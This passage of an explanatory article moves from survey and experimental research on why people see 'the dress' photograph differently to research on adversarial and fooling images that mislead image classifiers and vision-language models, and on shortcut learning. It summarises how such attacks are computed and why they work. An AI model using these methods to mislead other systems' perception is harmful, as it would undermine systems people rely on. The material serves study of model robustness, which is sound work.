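The proportions differ between surveys. In the study by Lafer-Sousa and colleagues, 57 per cent of people saw blue and black and 30 per cent saw white and gold. In Wallisch's online survey, which began in March 2015, 59 per cent of 8,084 people had seen white and gold and 27 per cent blue and black. In a second survey of 5,333 people a year later, the figures were 56 and 31 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent in both of Wallisch's surveys had seen white and black, a combination that neither light in the worked example would produce.

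Wallisch asked what people had seen the first time, while Lafer-Sousa and colleagues showed them the picture again, at about a third of its original size. Both differences may have affected the answers. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that more people reported white and gold when the picture was larger, and fewer did when it was blurred. A fuller analysis, *#TheDress: Categorical perception of an ambiguous color image* (Lafer-Sousa and Conway, 2017), found that people who had seen the picture before, or who knew the dress's true colours, were more likely to see blue and black. No single survey can therefore establish what share of people in general see each pair of colours.

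### Do the two groups assume different lights?

Shadows are bluish, so a viewer who discounts a shadow should see the dress as less blue. Wallisch asked people whether they thought the dress was in shadow. Those who did were more likely to have seen white and gold, with a gap of about 20 per cent in the first survey and 40 per cent in the second. About four in five of those who thought it was in shadow had seen white and gold, according to Live Science's *Remember 'The Dress'?*. People who thought the light was natural were also more likely to have seen white and gold than those who thought it was artificial.

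These answers fit the theory, but the colours people saw could have shaped their beliefs about the lighting. Someone who sees a white dress in a bluish picture may conclude that it is in shadow. The participants were also recalling their first impression, in some cases after a year.

Witzel and colleagues measured the assumed light more directly. They asked 31 people to adjust the colour of a disc on a screen to match the cloth, then the lace, and later the light they thought was falling on the dress. People who chose a bluer light tended to see a whiter and more golden dress. The correlation was −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Squared, this means the assumed light accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in the colours people saw.

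When the researchers excluded statistical outliers, the correlation strengthened to −0.72, which accounts for about half of the variation. They suspect that the outliers had matched the light in the background by mistake. That is plausible, because people find it hard to judge the colour of light, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results. When they used colour names instead of the disc, the correlation was −0.43. The relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

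Toscani and colleagues gave people an easier way to show what light they assumed. They added a ball to the photograph and asked 38 people to adjust its colour and lighting until it looked like a white ball in that scene. A white ball takes on the colour of the light around it. With the ball in front of the dress, people who saw white and gold tended to make it bluer than the others did. The researchers found no such difference with the ball in the bright area behind the dress, though the change between the two positions was not itself statistically significant. The two groups set the light to similar intensities. The results support only part of the worked example, where the two assumed lights differ in brightness as well as colour.

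Experiments that change the apparent lighting give stronger evidence about cause. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues used scenes with obvious lighting, in which a tint covered everything, including the skin of the model wearing the dress. Witzel and colleagues objected that the tint might have altered the dress's apparent colours by simple contrast, which makes even a plain grey patch look yellower in blue surroundings. This contrast cannot explain why people disagree about one unchanged photograph.

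Witzel and colleagues therefore made two scenes in which contrast would have the opposite effect. In one, a woman wearing the dress stands in shade with a sunset behind her. In the other, she stands in sunlight in front of a dark cave. The area around the dress is lighter in the sunset picture, so contrast alone should make the dress look darker there. But viewers tended to describe it as white and gold in the shade and blue and black in the sun.

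Nine people saw the shade picture first and 11 saw the sun picture, and each group then tended to describe the original photograph the same way as the picture it had just seen. The researchers acknowledge that, with only 20 people, one group might have contained more white and gold viewers by chance. Lafer-Sousa and Conway found that seeing a blue and black version first made people more likely to see blue and black in the original, but a white and gold version had almost no influence. Witzel and colleagues compared their two groups only with each other, so we cannot tell from their result whether one or both pictures had an effect. Both studies still found that a picture with clear lighting can change how people see the ambiguous one.

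### Why people assume different lights

A small difference in what people expect could be enough to divide them completely. Wallisch explains this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining earlier expectations with new evidence. For two possible lights, it says:

odds after seeing the picture = odds beforehand × (probability of the picture under bluish light / probability of the picture under yellowish light)

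Suppose both lights explain the photograph equally well, so the fraction is 1. A viewer who initially gives bluish light a 55 per cent probability will still favour it, and one who gives it 45 per cent will favour yellowish light. If the visual system keeps only the more likely reading, the first viewer sees white and gold and the second sees blue and black.

If the picture also showed a person whose skin had a colour 20 times as probable under yellowish light as under bluish light, the first viewer's probability for bluish light would fall from 55 to about 6 per cent, and the second viewer's from 45 to about 4 per cent. Both would then see blue and black. This would explain why people disagree about the original but mostly agree when the lighting is obvious. Skin is a realistic example, since Lafer-Sousa and Conway found that people could work out the light from skin colour alone.

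Wallisch suggested that people expect the kind of light they are used to. Early risers see more daylight, which is bluish, while late risers spend more of their waking hours under artificial light, which until recently was mostly yellowish. In both surveys, the more strongly people identified as early risers, the more likely they were to have seen the dress as white and gold. Late risers were also more likely to assume that the dress was in artificial light.

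Rising early is only a rough guide to the light a person has seen, and its effect is hard to measure. IFLScience reported that the most extreme early risers were 11 per cent more likely than the most extreme late risers to see white and gold in the first survey, and 40 per cent more likely in the second. Wallisch was puzzled by the increase and suggested that fewer people answered carelessly once the excitement had passed. Lafer-Sousa and Conway found only weak support for a link with rising early. In Slate's *Two Years Later, We Finally Know Why People Saw “The Dress” Differently* (2017), Wallisch called the effect subtle and said he was an exception to it. He is an extreme late riser, but he saw the dress as white and gold for four days and as blue and black after that.

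Age has a larger but less regular effect. In Wallisch's surveys, the share who saw white and gold rose from about half in late adolescence to just over 60 per cent in middle age, then fell to about 30 per cent by age 75. Ageing changes both the eye and the way people live, so this pattern cannot show whether experience is responsible.

Witzel and colleagues concluded that viewers interpret this particular scene differently and need not differ in their expectations about light in general. They asked the same 31 people to adjust a disc until it looked grey. People who expect bluish light everywhere should accept a slightly bluish colour as grey, but the settings had almost no correlation with how people saw the dress (−0.02).

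*Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* reports a result in the opposite direction. Among 52 young observers, those who saw white and gold needed significantly more blue in a light before they called it pure white. Neither group of participants was large, and judging white may differ from judging grey, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Wallisch describes a study by Rabin and colleagues in which people with denser macular pigment, a yellow layer at the centre of the retina that filters blue light, were more likely to see white and gold. The effect was modest, so it probably cannot explain the whole split. *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* mentions another association, with pupil size. Wallisch also cites a twin study that attributed about a third of the variation to genes and the rest to the environment. These findings don't exclude the constancy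 explanation, since the eye and the lighting a person assumes could both affect what they see.

Lafer-Sousa and Conway found that people who saw blue and black tended to focus on a blue part of the dress, while those who saw white and gold focused on a golden part. People seemed to treat the part they were not looking at as colourless, so they saw the cloth as white or the lace as black. It is unclear whether this focus causes the colours people see or results from them. Attention does seem to matter for constancy in general. *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* reached the conclusion in its title by testing how well people could find the odd one out among pictures of dragons.

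Some viewers may also rely more on context than others. Toscani and colleagues added flower patterns to the dress and showed the results to seven people who saw the original as white and five who saw it as blue. Flowers lighter than the cloth should make the cloth look darker. When shown these, three or four of the seven changed their answer to blue, depending on the pattern, while no more than one of the five changed theirs. These groups are tiny, but Wallisch likewise found that most people whose perception had switched had gone from white and gold to blue and black, though some of them had presumably learned the true colours in the meantime.

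### Two categories or a continuum?

How sharply viewers divide depends partly on how researchers ask about the colours. Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other* describes an experiment in which Bosco Tjan and colleagues asked students to match the dress to patches on a scale of blues and yellows. The matches were spread along the scale, but when the same students named the colours, most gave one of the two usual answers. Letting viewers describe the dress freely does not fully remove the effect of categories, because researchers still have to sort the descriptions. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues counted "white, brown" and "gray, brown" as white and gold, and "light blue, gray" as blue and black.

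They also found groups in the colour matches, which do not depend on names. The matches had three peaks, corresponding to blue and black, white and gold, and blue and brown. In the later analysis, Lafer-Sousa and Conway described blue and brown as a transition between two main categories. The study with traditional colour-vision tests found that the matches formed a continuum along the range of daylight colours, but those for the bright part of the dress fell into two nearly distinct clusters. Sixteen of its 52 observers reported a combination other than blue and black or white and gold.

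These results are compatible if most people see colours near one of two points and a sizeable minority see colours in between. The gap between the two main groups exists without colour names, though the names make it look larger than it is.

Researchers also disagree about what separates the groups. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that the colour matches made by people who saw white and gold differed from the others' in both lightness and hue. Toscani and colleagues, who tested a much smaller group, found a reliable difference only in lightness. When two people call the cloth "white" and "blue", part of their disagreement may be about how light it looks.

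### How the dress differs from an ordinary illusion

The dress is blue and black, but the photograph doesn't contain enough information to establish that. People who see white and gold are therefore wrong about the garment without misreading the photograph, and those who see the right colours have no better evidence. Wallisch raised this point against a brain-scanning study that had treated blue and black as the accurate perception of the picture. If the standard were the pixel colours, the most accurate viewers would be the 11 per cent who told Lafer-Sousa and colleagues that the dress was blue and brown.

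An illusion is a systematic difference between how a stimulus looks and how it physically is, and most known illusions affect nearly everybody in the same direction. *When stripes in clothes deceive*, a cross-cultural study, reports that a dress with horizontal stripes looked thinner than a plain one of the same width to participants from both cultures tested. Measuring the two dresses with a ruler shows that the participants were wrong, but measuring the pixels of the famous photograph would not show whether its dress is blue or white, because both answers fit the same pixels.

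That makes it more like the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can appear to face either of two ways. Most people can switch between the two views of the cube once they understand how it works, but few can do this with the dress. Witzel and colleagues think the photograph is too realistic for that, because viewers believe they are seeing a real dress, which has only one set of colours.

Vision scientists already knew about ambiguous shapes. But until the dress appeared, they thought everybody with normal colour vision experienced colour illusions alike, according to Conway, Lafer-Sousa and Hermann's *Mechanisms of color perception and cognition covered by #thedress* (2016). Jay Neitz, who had studied individual differences in colour vision for 30 years, called the disagreement over the dress "one of the biggest individual differences I’ve ever seen", as Discover's *What Color Is This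 Dress?* reported.

People who passed a standard test of colour vision still disagreed about the dress. Witzel and colleagues screened their participants with Ishihara plates, as did Lafer-Sousa and colleagues in their laboratory. These plates detect red-green colour blindness by having people read numbers made of coloured dots. They do not test what a person assumes when the light is uncertain. More detailed tests have since found average differences between people who see the dress differently, but researchers knew whom to compare only because of the photograph.

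Researchers know roughly why the dress divides people, but producing another picture like it is still not easy. According to Witzel and colleagues, by early 2017 only one other photograph, of a jacket, seemed to have a comparable effect, and it was also accidental. They argue that a complete explanation would allow researchers to create such an image on purpose. *Individual Differences in Colour Perception*, a later study of disputed images, examines the role of pale and complementary colours.

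## Images altered to fool a classifier

Vision scientists have found it hard to make a second picture like the dress, but researchers can easily make images that fool a classifier. Adversarial examples, such as the photographs that AlexNet labelled as ostriches, are altered versions of ordinary pictures. Fooling images look like static or abstract patterns to people, but the classifier confidently labels them as familiar objects.

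### The first findings

Szegedy and colleagues could alter every picture they tried so that it got a wrong label, in every network they studied. Random changes did much less harm. When the researchers added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, about half still got the right label. Changes computed to fool the classifier reduced accuracy to zero, though they were only about one sixteenth as large.

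Changes computed to fool one digit-reading network also made another misread 20 per cent of the digits, though stronger random noise caused it no errors. Some also fooled networks trained on a completely separate set of digits. The fault therefore could not come only from chance details of one network's training.

A year later, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made "fooling images" with a program that repeatedly changed images at random and kept the changes that raised a classifier's confidence in some label (*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, 2014). They had hoped for recognisable pictures but got images that looked nothing like digits, which a digit-reading network labelled as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet, which chooses among 1,000 labels, was harder to fool with static, though the program still reached 99 per cent confidence for 45 of the labels. Regular patterns worked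 better, with a median confidence of 88 per cent, about the same as for real photographs.

Many of these patterns contained a fragment of the object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Extra copies of the fragment often raised the classifier's confidence a little, even when no real object would have so many.

A classifier of this kind divides all possible images among its labels, so the region for each label can extend far beyond the training pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that fooling one may not require a search. In one test, a digit-reading network received 10,000 images of random static and assigned more than half of its confidence to a single digit for 98 per cent of them. This was partly because the network had to choose among ten digits. When it scored each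 digit separately, and so could reject all ten, it still accepted a digit for 68 per cent of the images.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained their networks with an extra label for fooling images. AlexNet's median confidence for new fooling images fell from 88 to 12 per cent, but retraining did not help the digit-reading network, even after 15 rounds.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a simple classifier tells birds from bicycles by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. A positive score means "bird" and a negative one "bicycle". Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If the first pixel changes by δ₁, the second by δ₂ and so on, then

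change in score = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀δ₁₀₀₀₀

In the worst case, every pixel changes by 0.01, or 1 per cent of the range, in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0, so an image of a bird that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and is classified as a bicycle.

If each pixel instead moves up or down at random, most of the terms cancel. The typical shift in the score is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the bird still scores about 0.6. For random changes to typically shift the score by 1.0, each change would have to be 100 times larger, which is the whole range from black to white.

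The worst-case change to an image shifts a classifier's output in proportion to the number of pixels, while random noise of the same strength shifts it only in proportion to the square root of that number. The gap between the two therefore widens as images get larger, which is why a classifier can tolerate heavy noise and still fail after a change that nobody can see.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this arithmetic is the main cause of adversarial examples. Deep networks are not simple sums, but their designers choose components that behave almost like sums because this makes the networks easier to train. The researchers first tested a simple-sum classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Worst-case changes that left the digits readable raised the error rate to 99 per cent, so the failure does not require a deep network. They then computed changes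 for a deep network as if it were also a simple sum, and it misclassified 89 per cent of the altered digits.

Their account also helps to explain why changes that fool one network can fool others. If different networks learn something close to the same sum, the same change should fool them in the same way. The researchers gave a simple linear classifier the altered digits that had fooled a deep network. When the linear classifier was also wrong, it gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 85 per cent of the time.

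Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that respond to patterns people cannot see. It also does not make the failure inevitable. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on altered digits from 89 to 18 per cent with adversarial training, in which a program keeps altering the training pictures to fool the network and trains it to give the right labels anyway. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes an objection by Tanay and Griffin, who thought linearity was not a sufficient explanation. They pointed to the boundary between two labels, which can tilt in directions where the pictures hardly vary until it runs very close to the pictures.

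### Rare errors close to almost every input

Nobody can say exactly where the boundary between images of birds and images of bicycles should run, so Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used an artificial task with a known answer. Each input was a point with 500 coordinates on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network had to tell which sphere the point was on.

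After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but a deliberate search of the inner sphere found points it misclassified. These were on average only 0.18 away from a random starting point. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The misclassified points were on the sphere itself, and so within the training distribution, but they were too rare to show up among 20 million random test points.

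A simpler network shows how this can happen. It squares the coordinates of a point (after rotating them), multiplies each square by a learned number and adds up the results:

score = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

The classifier answers "inner" if the score is below 1. It is right everywhere only if every α is between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 α values were outside that range, but the estimated error rate was about one in 10²⁰.

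The network is accurate because a typical point has some of its length along every coordinate, so the αs that are too high and too low cancel out. If the αs average 0.8, a typical inner point scores about 0.8 and a typical outer point about 1.3² × 0.8 = 1.35, and the network classifies both correctly. It misclassifies an inner point that has most of its length along coordinates where α is above 1, but random sampling almost never produces one. With 50 million training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary.

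Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere must have errors near most of its points. The average distance to the nearest error can be at most roughly

distance ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where n is the number of coordinates. Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal curve into a number of standard deviations. With 500 coordinates, an error rate of 1 per cent gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21. Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only doubles the distance.

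This theorem does not carry over directly to photographs. On real handwritten digits, a network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3 from the digits. The researchers described a set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the digits at an average distance of 6.6, so the network was far more fragile than its error rate required. Even for the spheres, vulnerability depends on how the classifier is built. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) used a modest amount of data and the distances between points to build a classifier that makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attacker.

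### Predictive patterns that people do not use

The errors on the spheres are simply mistakes, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples have a different origin. Ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that predict the right label, although people neither notice nor use them. A network learns to use these patterns, and an attacker can then reverse them without visibly changing the picture.

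The researchers define a feature as any number f(x) computed from a picture x. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish two properties:

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to have the same sign as the right label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture.

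A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps the classifier on ordinary pictures and hurts it under attack.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They then altered each training picture slightly until the network gave it a chosen wrong label, and stored it under that label. A picture that still looked like a bird to people might therefore be stored as "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

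In one version they chose each wrong label at random. In the other they shifted the labels in a fixed way, so that all the birds became cats, for example. A network that learned from the visible shapes in the shifted version would call real birds cats and score close to zero. They also ran the experiment on a selection from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on real ImageNet pictures |
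|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, shifted wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The new networks must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for real pictures of cats.

The journal Distill published several replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that small changes can also slightly strengthen visible features. With random labels, a classifier could learn from those features instead. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. It scored 23.5 per cent on real pictures after training on the random version, but only 6.8 per cent after training on the shifted version, which is worse than guessing. The shifted version is therefore the better evidence, even though its scores are lower.

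Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the experiment can work without altering the pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label its own training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained on those pictures and wrong labels scored 49.7 per cent on the real test. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network. If that network tends to label green pictures as frogs, for example, a new network trained on its mistakes will learn to do the same, and will often be right.

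In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that fooled one network but fooled a newly trained one only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the usual kind. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network scored only 2.5 per cent on real pictures, so these changes contained almost nothing that helped with recognition.

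In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist and said they had never meant to claim that useful features explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran's result also gave them a strong reply to Wallace. Nakkiran's labels came from the first network's answers too, but they taught the new network almost nothing about real pictures. So a network's answers are not enough to teach another network about real pictures, and the altered pictures must also contain useful features.

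A later paper, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), supports this mixed view. It repeated the main experiment with similar results, then estimated how many adversarial examples of each kind ordinary attacks produce. With very small changes, a sizeable share were bugs, while larger changes mostly used non-robust features. Flipping, cropping or slightly rotating the image also affected the two kinds differently. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95 per cent of the time, but those designed not to carry over went back to the right label 86 per cent of the time.

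Crawford and colleagues were less successful with another of the 2019 experiments. Ilyas and colleagues had built a set of training pictures meant to contain mainly robust features, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues found that the pictures still contained non-robust features, and that a network trained on them in the ordinary way was only 2 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 62 per cent after adversarial training.

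### Many features in the same directions

A newer explanation concerns how networks store features, which they represent as directions in the space of their internal activity. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but it can store many more features if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works well on ordinary pictures because only a few features are present at a time, so they seldom interfere.

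An attacker can make a network's features interfere with each other. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "ostrich" feature by 0.1. Activating one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "ostrich", but activating all 100 by that amount adds 1.0. The arithmetic is the same as in the pixel example, and an attacker can exploit it again at each layer of the network.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether overlap between features makes a network easier to disrupt. They used small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, and controlled the overlap by changing how often each feature appeared in the data. More overlap generally made the networks easier to disrupt, except around the point where they arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which is meant to make networks harder to disrupt, also reduced the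 overlap.

The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody can measure its superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis trained a second network to break down ResNet18's activity into separate features. This worked better for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that their features overlapped less. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351, though a weaker one barely changed it. The researchers could not vary the superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on its robustness, so they have not shown that superposition causes its failures.

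*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from toy models and vision transformers, a common type of image network. Superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but the experiments do not show that it is necessary.

The explanations based on superposition and on useful features can both be true. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network could learn from the altered pictures in the 2019 experiment because the pictures activated overlapping combinations of useful features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes networks drop non-robust features because they cause errors under attack, which leaves fewer features to overlap.

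Researchers still don't agree on why altered images fool classifiers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* offers another explanation, that the set of images a network assigns to a category varies in far too many independent ways. If so, making networks robust would require shrinking those sets, which might also remove many fooling images.

### How robust current models are

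Adversarial training makes image classifiers much harder to fool, but they are still far less accurate on altered images than on unaltered ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist attack. Eleven of them correctly labelled 70 to 79 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, or about 1.6 per cent of the range, their accuracy fell to between 39 and 54 per cent. The strongest models in the study did better.

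Vision-language models that answer in text have the same weakness. Many of them process pictures with a component from CLIP. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that noise too faint for people to see makes these models significantly worse at tasks such as describing pictures and answering questions about them.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that the performance of models without special training fell to near zero under attack. Adversarial training improved it substantially, as did randomly transforming each picture before the model receives it. The second defence takes much less computation and brought ordinary models up to about the level of the specially trained ones. These results warrant caution because an attacker who knows about a defence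 may find a way around it. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that many defences had already failed.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on naturally difficult pictures, including pictures with misleading words in them. It found that versions of CLIP trained to withstand small pixel changes could be more vulnerable to these pictures than ordinary versions.

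## What training on images and labels leaves out

Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn from patterns too faint for people to notice. Such a pattern is one example of a cue, a feature of a picture that helps to predict its label. Most cues are easier to see, such as the grass around a cow. A general argument starts from these cues and concludes that any system trained only on pictures and labels will have blind spots, kinds of input on which it fails systematically because of how it learned. The argument has four steps:

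1. Labels reward a network for using any cue that predicts them.
2. Several cues usually predict a label equally well in the training pictures.
3. Nothing in training picks out the cue that people use.
4. The network will therefore fail where the cues come apart, and the training pictures show roughly where that is.

### The goldfish detector that learned water

*SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* describes a way to find out what a classifier has learned. Much as with fooling images, a program adjusts a random picture to raise the classifier's score for one label. For the "goldfish" label of a real classifier, this produced scales and fins. The paper points out that if it had produced only water, the classifier would have learned where goldfish live, and would label any picture of water "goldfish".

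Their faulty detector is imaginary, but it is easy to see how training could produce one. Suppose that every training picture shows either a goldfish in water or something else on dry land. At least four rules fit all of these pictures:

| Picture | In training? | Rule: fish | Rule: water | Rule: both | Rule: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish in a pond | Yes | goldfish | goldfish | goldfish | goldfish |
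| Dog on a lawn | Yes | other | other | other | other |
| Goldfish on a kitchen table | No | goldfish | other | other | goldfish |
| Pond without fish | No | other | goldfish | other | goldfish |

Every rule is correct on the first two rows, so neither the labels nor a held-out test can distinguish between them. The rules give different answers only on the last two rows. Anyone can find these rows in advance by listing the combinations that never occur in training, much as comparing a vocabulary with the training text reveals under-trained tokens.

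The table also shows that the fourth step is too strong. A network that learned the fish rule would get both new pictures right. One that learned the water rule would get both wrong, and one that learned either of the other two rules would get one wrong. A tester can use the missing combinations to choose which pictures to try, but not to predict how the network will label them.

### Labels reward any cue that works

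Networks trained only on the backgrounds of photographs can still learn to label many pictures correctly. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad kinds, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and trained networks on versions with the object covered up. These networks correctly labelled about 40 to 50 per cent of new pictures, compared with the 11 per cent expected from guessing.

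Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 review of shortcuts includes a more worrying example from medicine. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia based on how common it was there.

The second step is less secure, because cues in real photographs seldom predict a label equally well. Networks that learned from whole pictures of Xiao and colleagues' nine kinds scored between 87 and 98 per cent, far more than the background alone allowed. Networks limited to small details come closer to matching those that use the whole picture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of networks that could use only small patches of a photograph, without any information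 about how the patches fitted together. With patches 33 pixels wide, a network had the right label among its five best guesses for 86.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for a similar network without this limit. Patches only 9 pixels wide still gave 70 per cent. A network could therefore do well on ImageNet while almost ignoring the overall shape of objects.

The problem can arise even when cues aren't exactly tied. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites D'Amour and colleagues, who found that, across machine learning, models that perform equally well in training often behave differently in use.

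### How a network settles on one cue

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a laboratory version of the goldfish table. In their training pictures, the colour, shape, size and orientation of a simple figure always changed together, so each cue predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed the cues in every combination. Three very different kinds of network all used colour, and were close to 100 per cent accurate when colour determined the right answer. Two of them scored 33 per cent on the other cues, the same as guessing. The results changed little when the researchers repeated the training ten times from different random starting weights. When they left colour out, the networks mostly used size.

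Training therefore favours some cues over others, which is the first serious objection to the argument. Scimeca and colleagues explain this by arguing that training is more likely to end at a simple rule, because many more settings of the weights produce rules with short descriptions than rules with long ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an extreme example from Shah and colleagues, in which each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks and adversarial training did not help, though the 2026 work reports a way to find networks that do use the photographs.

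A network's design can also prevent a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues' network told stars and moons apart by their position in the picture. A convolutional network could not have done this, because it applies the same small filters everywhere. The usual error formula also allows shortcuts, since it lets a network stop learning once it has found a simple cue that works. A modified formula can force the network to use all the available information.

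When several features predict a label, training leads networks to rely on some more than others, but their choices match people's only by luck or by design. In an experiment with faces, Scimeca and colleagues found that when ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, networks generally relied on ethnicity more than the other two, which few developers would want.

### When more pictures help

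If simplicity decides between cues, the number of training pictures should matter, because a complicated rule is worth learning only if it prevents enough errors. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express this as a cost in bits:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + (number of pictures × bits wasted per picture)

The wasted bits measure how much worse the rule's predictions are than the best possible ones. In this theory, a network learns the rule that needs the fewest bits in total.

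As an invented example, suppose that a rule that identifies waterbirds by the background takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per picture, while a rule based on the bird's body takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.1 bits per picture. The background rule uses fewer bits in total up to 2,250 pictures (900 / 0.4), and the body rule uses fewer after that. The usual hope about scale is that more pictures will remove the shortcut in this way.

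But there may be a third rule, which works out where each photograph was taken and uses everything that is typical of that place. If it takes 50,000 bits and wastes none, it uses the fewest bits in total after 490,000 pictures (49,000 / 0.1). It is the most accurate rule on pictures from the training source, but it can fail in a new place. In this example, the network must train on between 2,250 and 490,000 pictures to learn the rule that people would want.

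The formula also implies that if goldfish and water always appear together, the two rules waste the same number of bits per picture, so the simpler rule still needs fewer bits in total however many such pictures the developers add. To change that, they need a different kind of picture, such as an empty pond. Marty and colleagues tested the theory by adding misleading colours and small watermarks to handwritten digits, and the networks switched between cues roughly as it predicts. The theory is harder to apply to photographs, which contain many more cues, and nobody can list them all.

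### Texture and shape

The most influential evidence that networks and people use different cues comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues' 2018 experiment. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and asked people and four networks trained on ImageNet what each picture showed. They then calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

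People's shape bias was 95.9 per cent, while the networks' ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 22.1 per cent. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81 per cent. This supports the argument well, since removing texture as a cue in training made the network rely more on shape.

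In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question what the experiment measured. They point out that a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a picture contained. When networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels, they recognised the shape in only 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 21 per cent, so in most pictures they recognised neither.

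Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the misleading texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. Both could have exaggerated the difference. Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead. They cut pictures into a grid of 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them, smoothed away the texture, or removed the colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

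| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 squares shuffled | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| 36 squares shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
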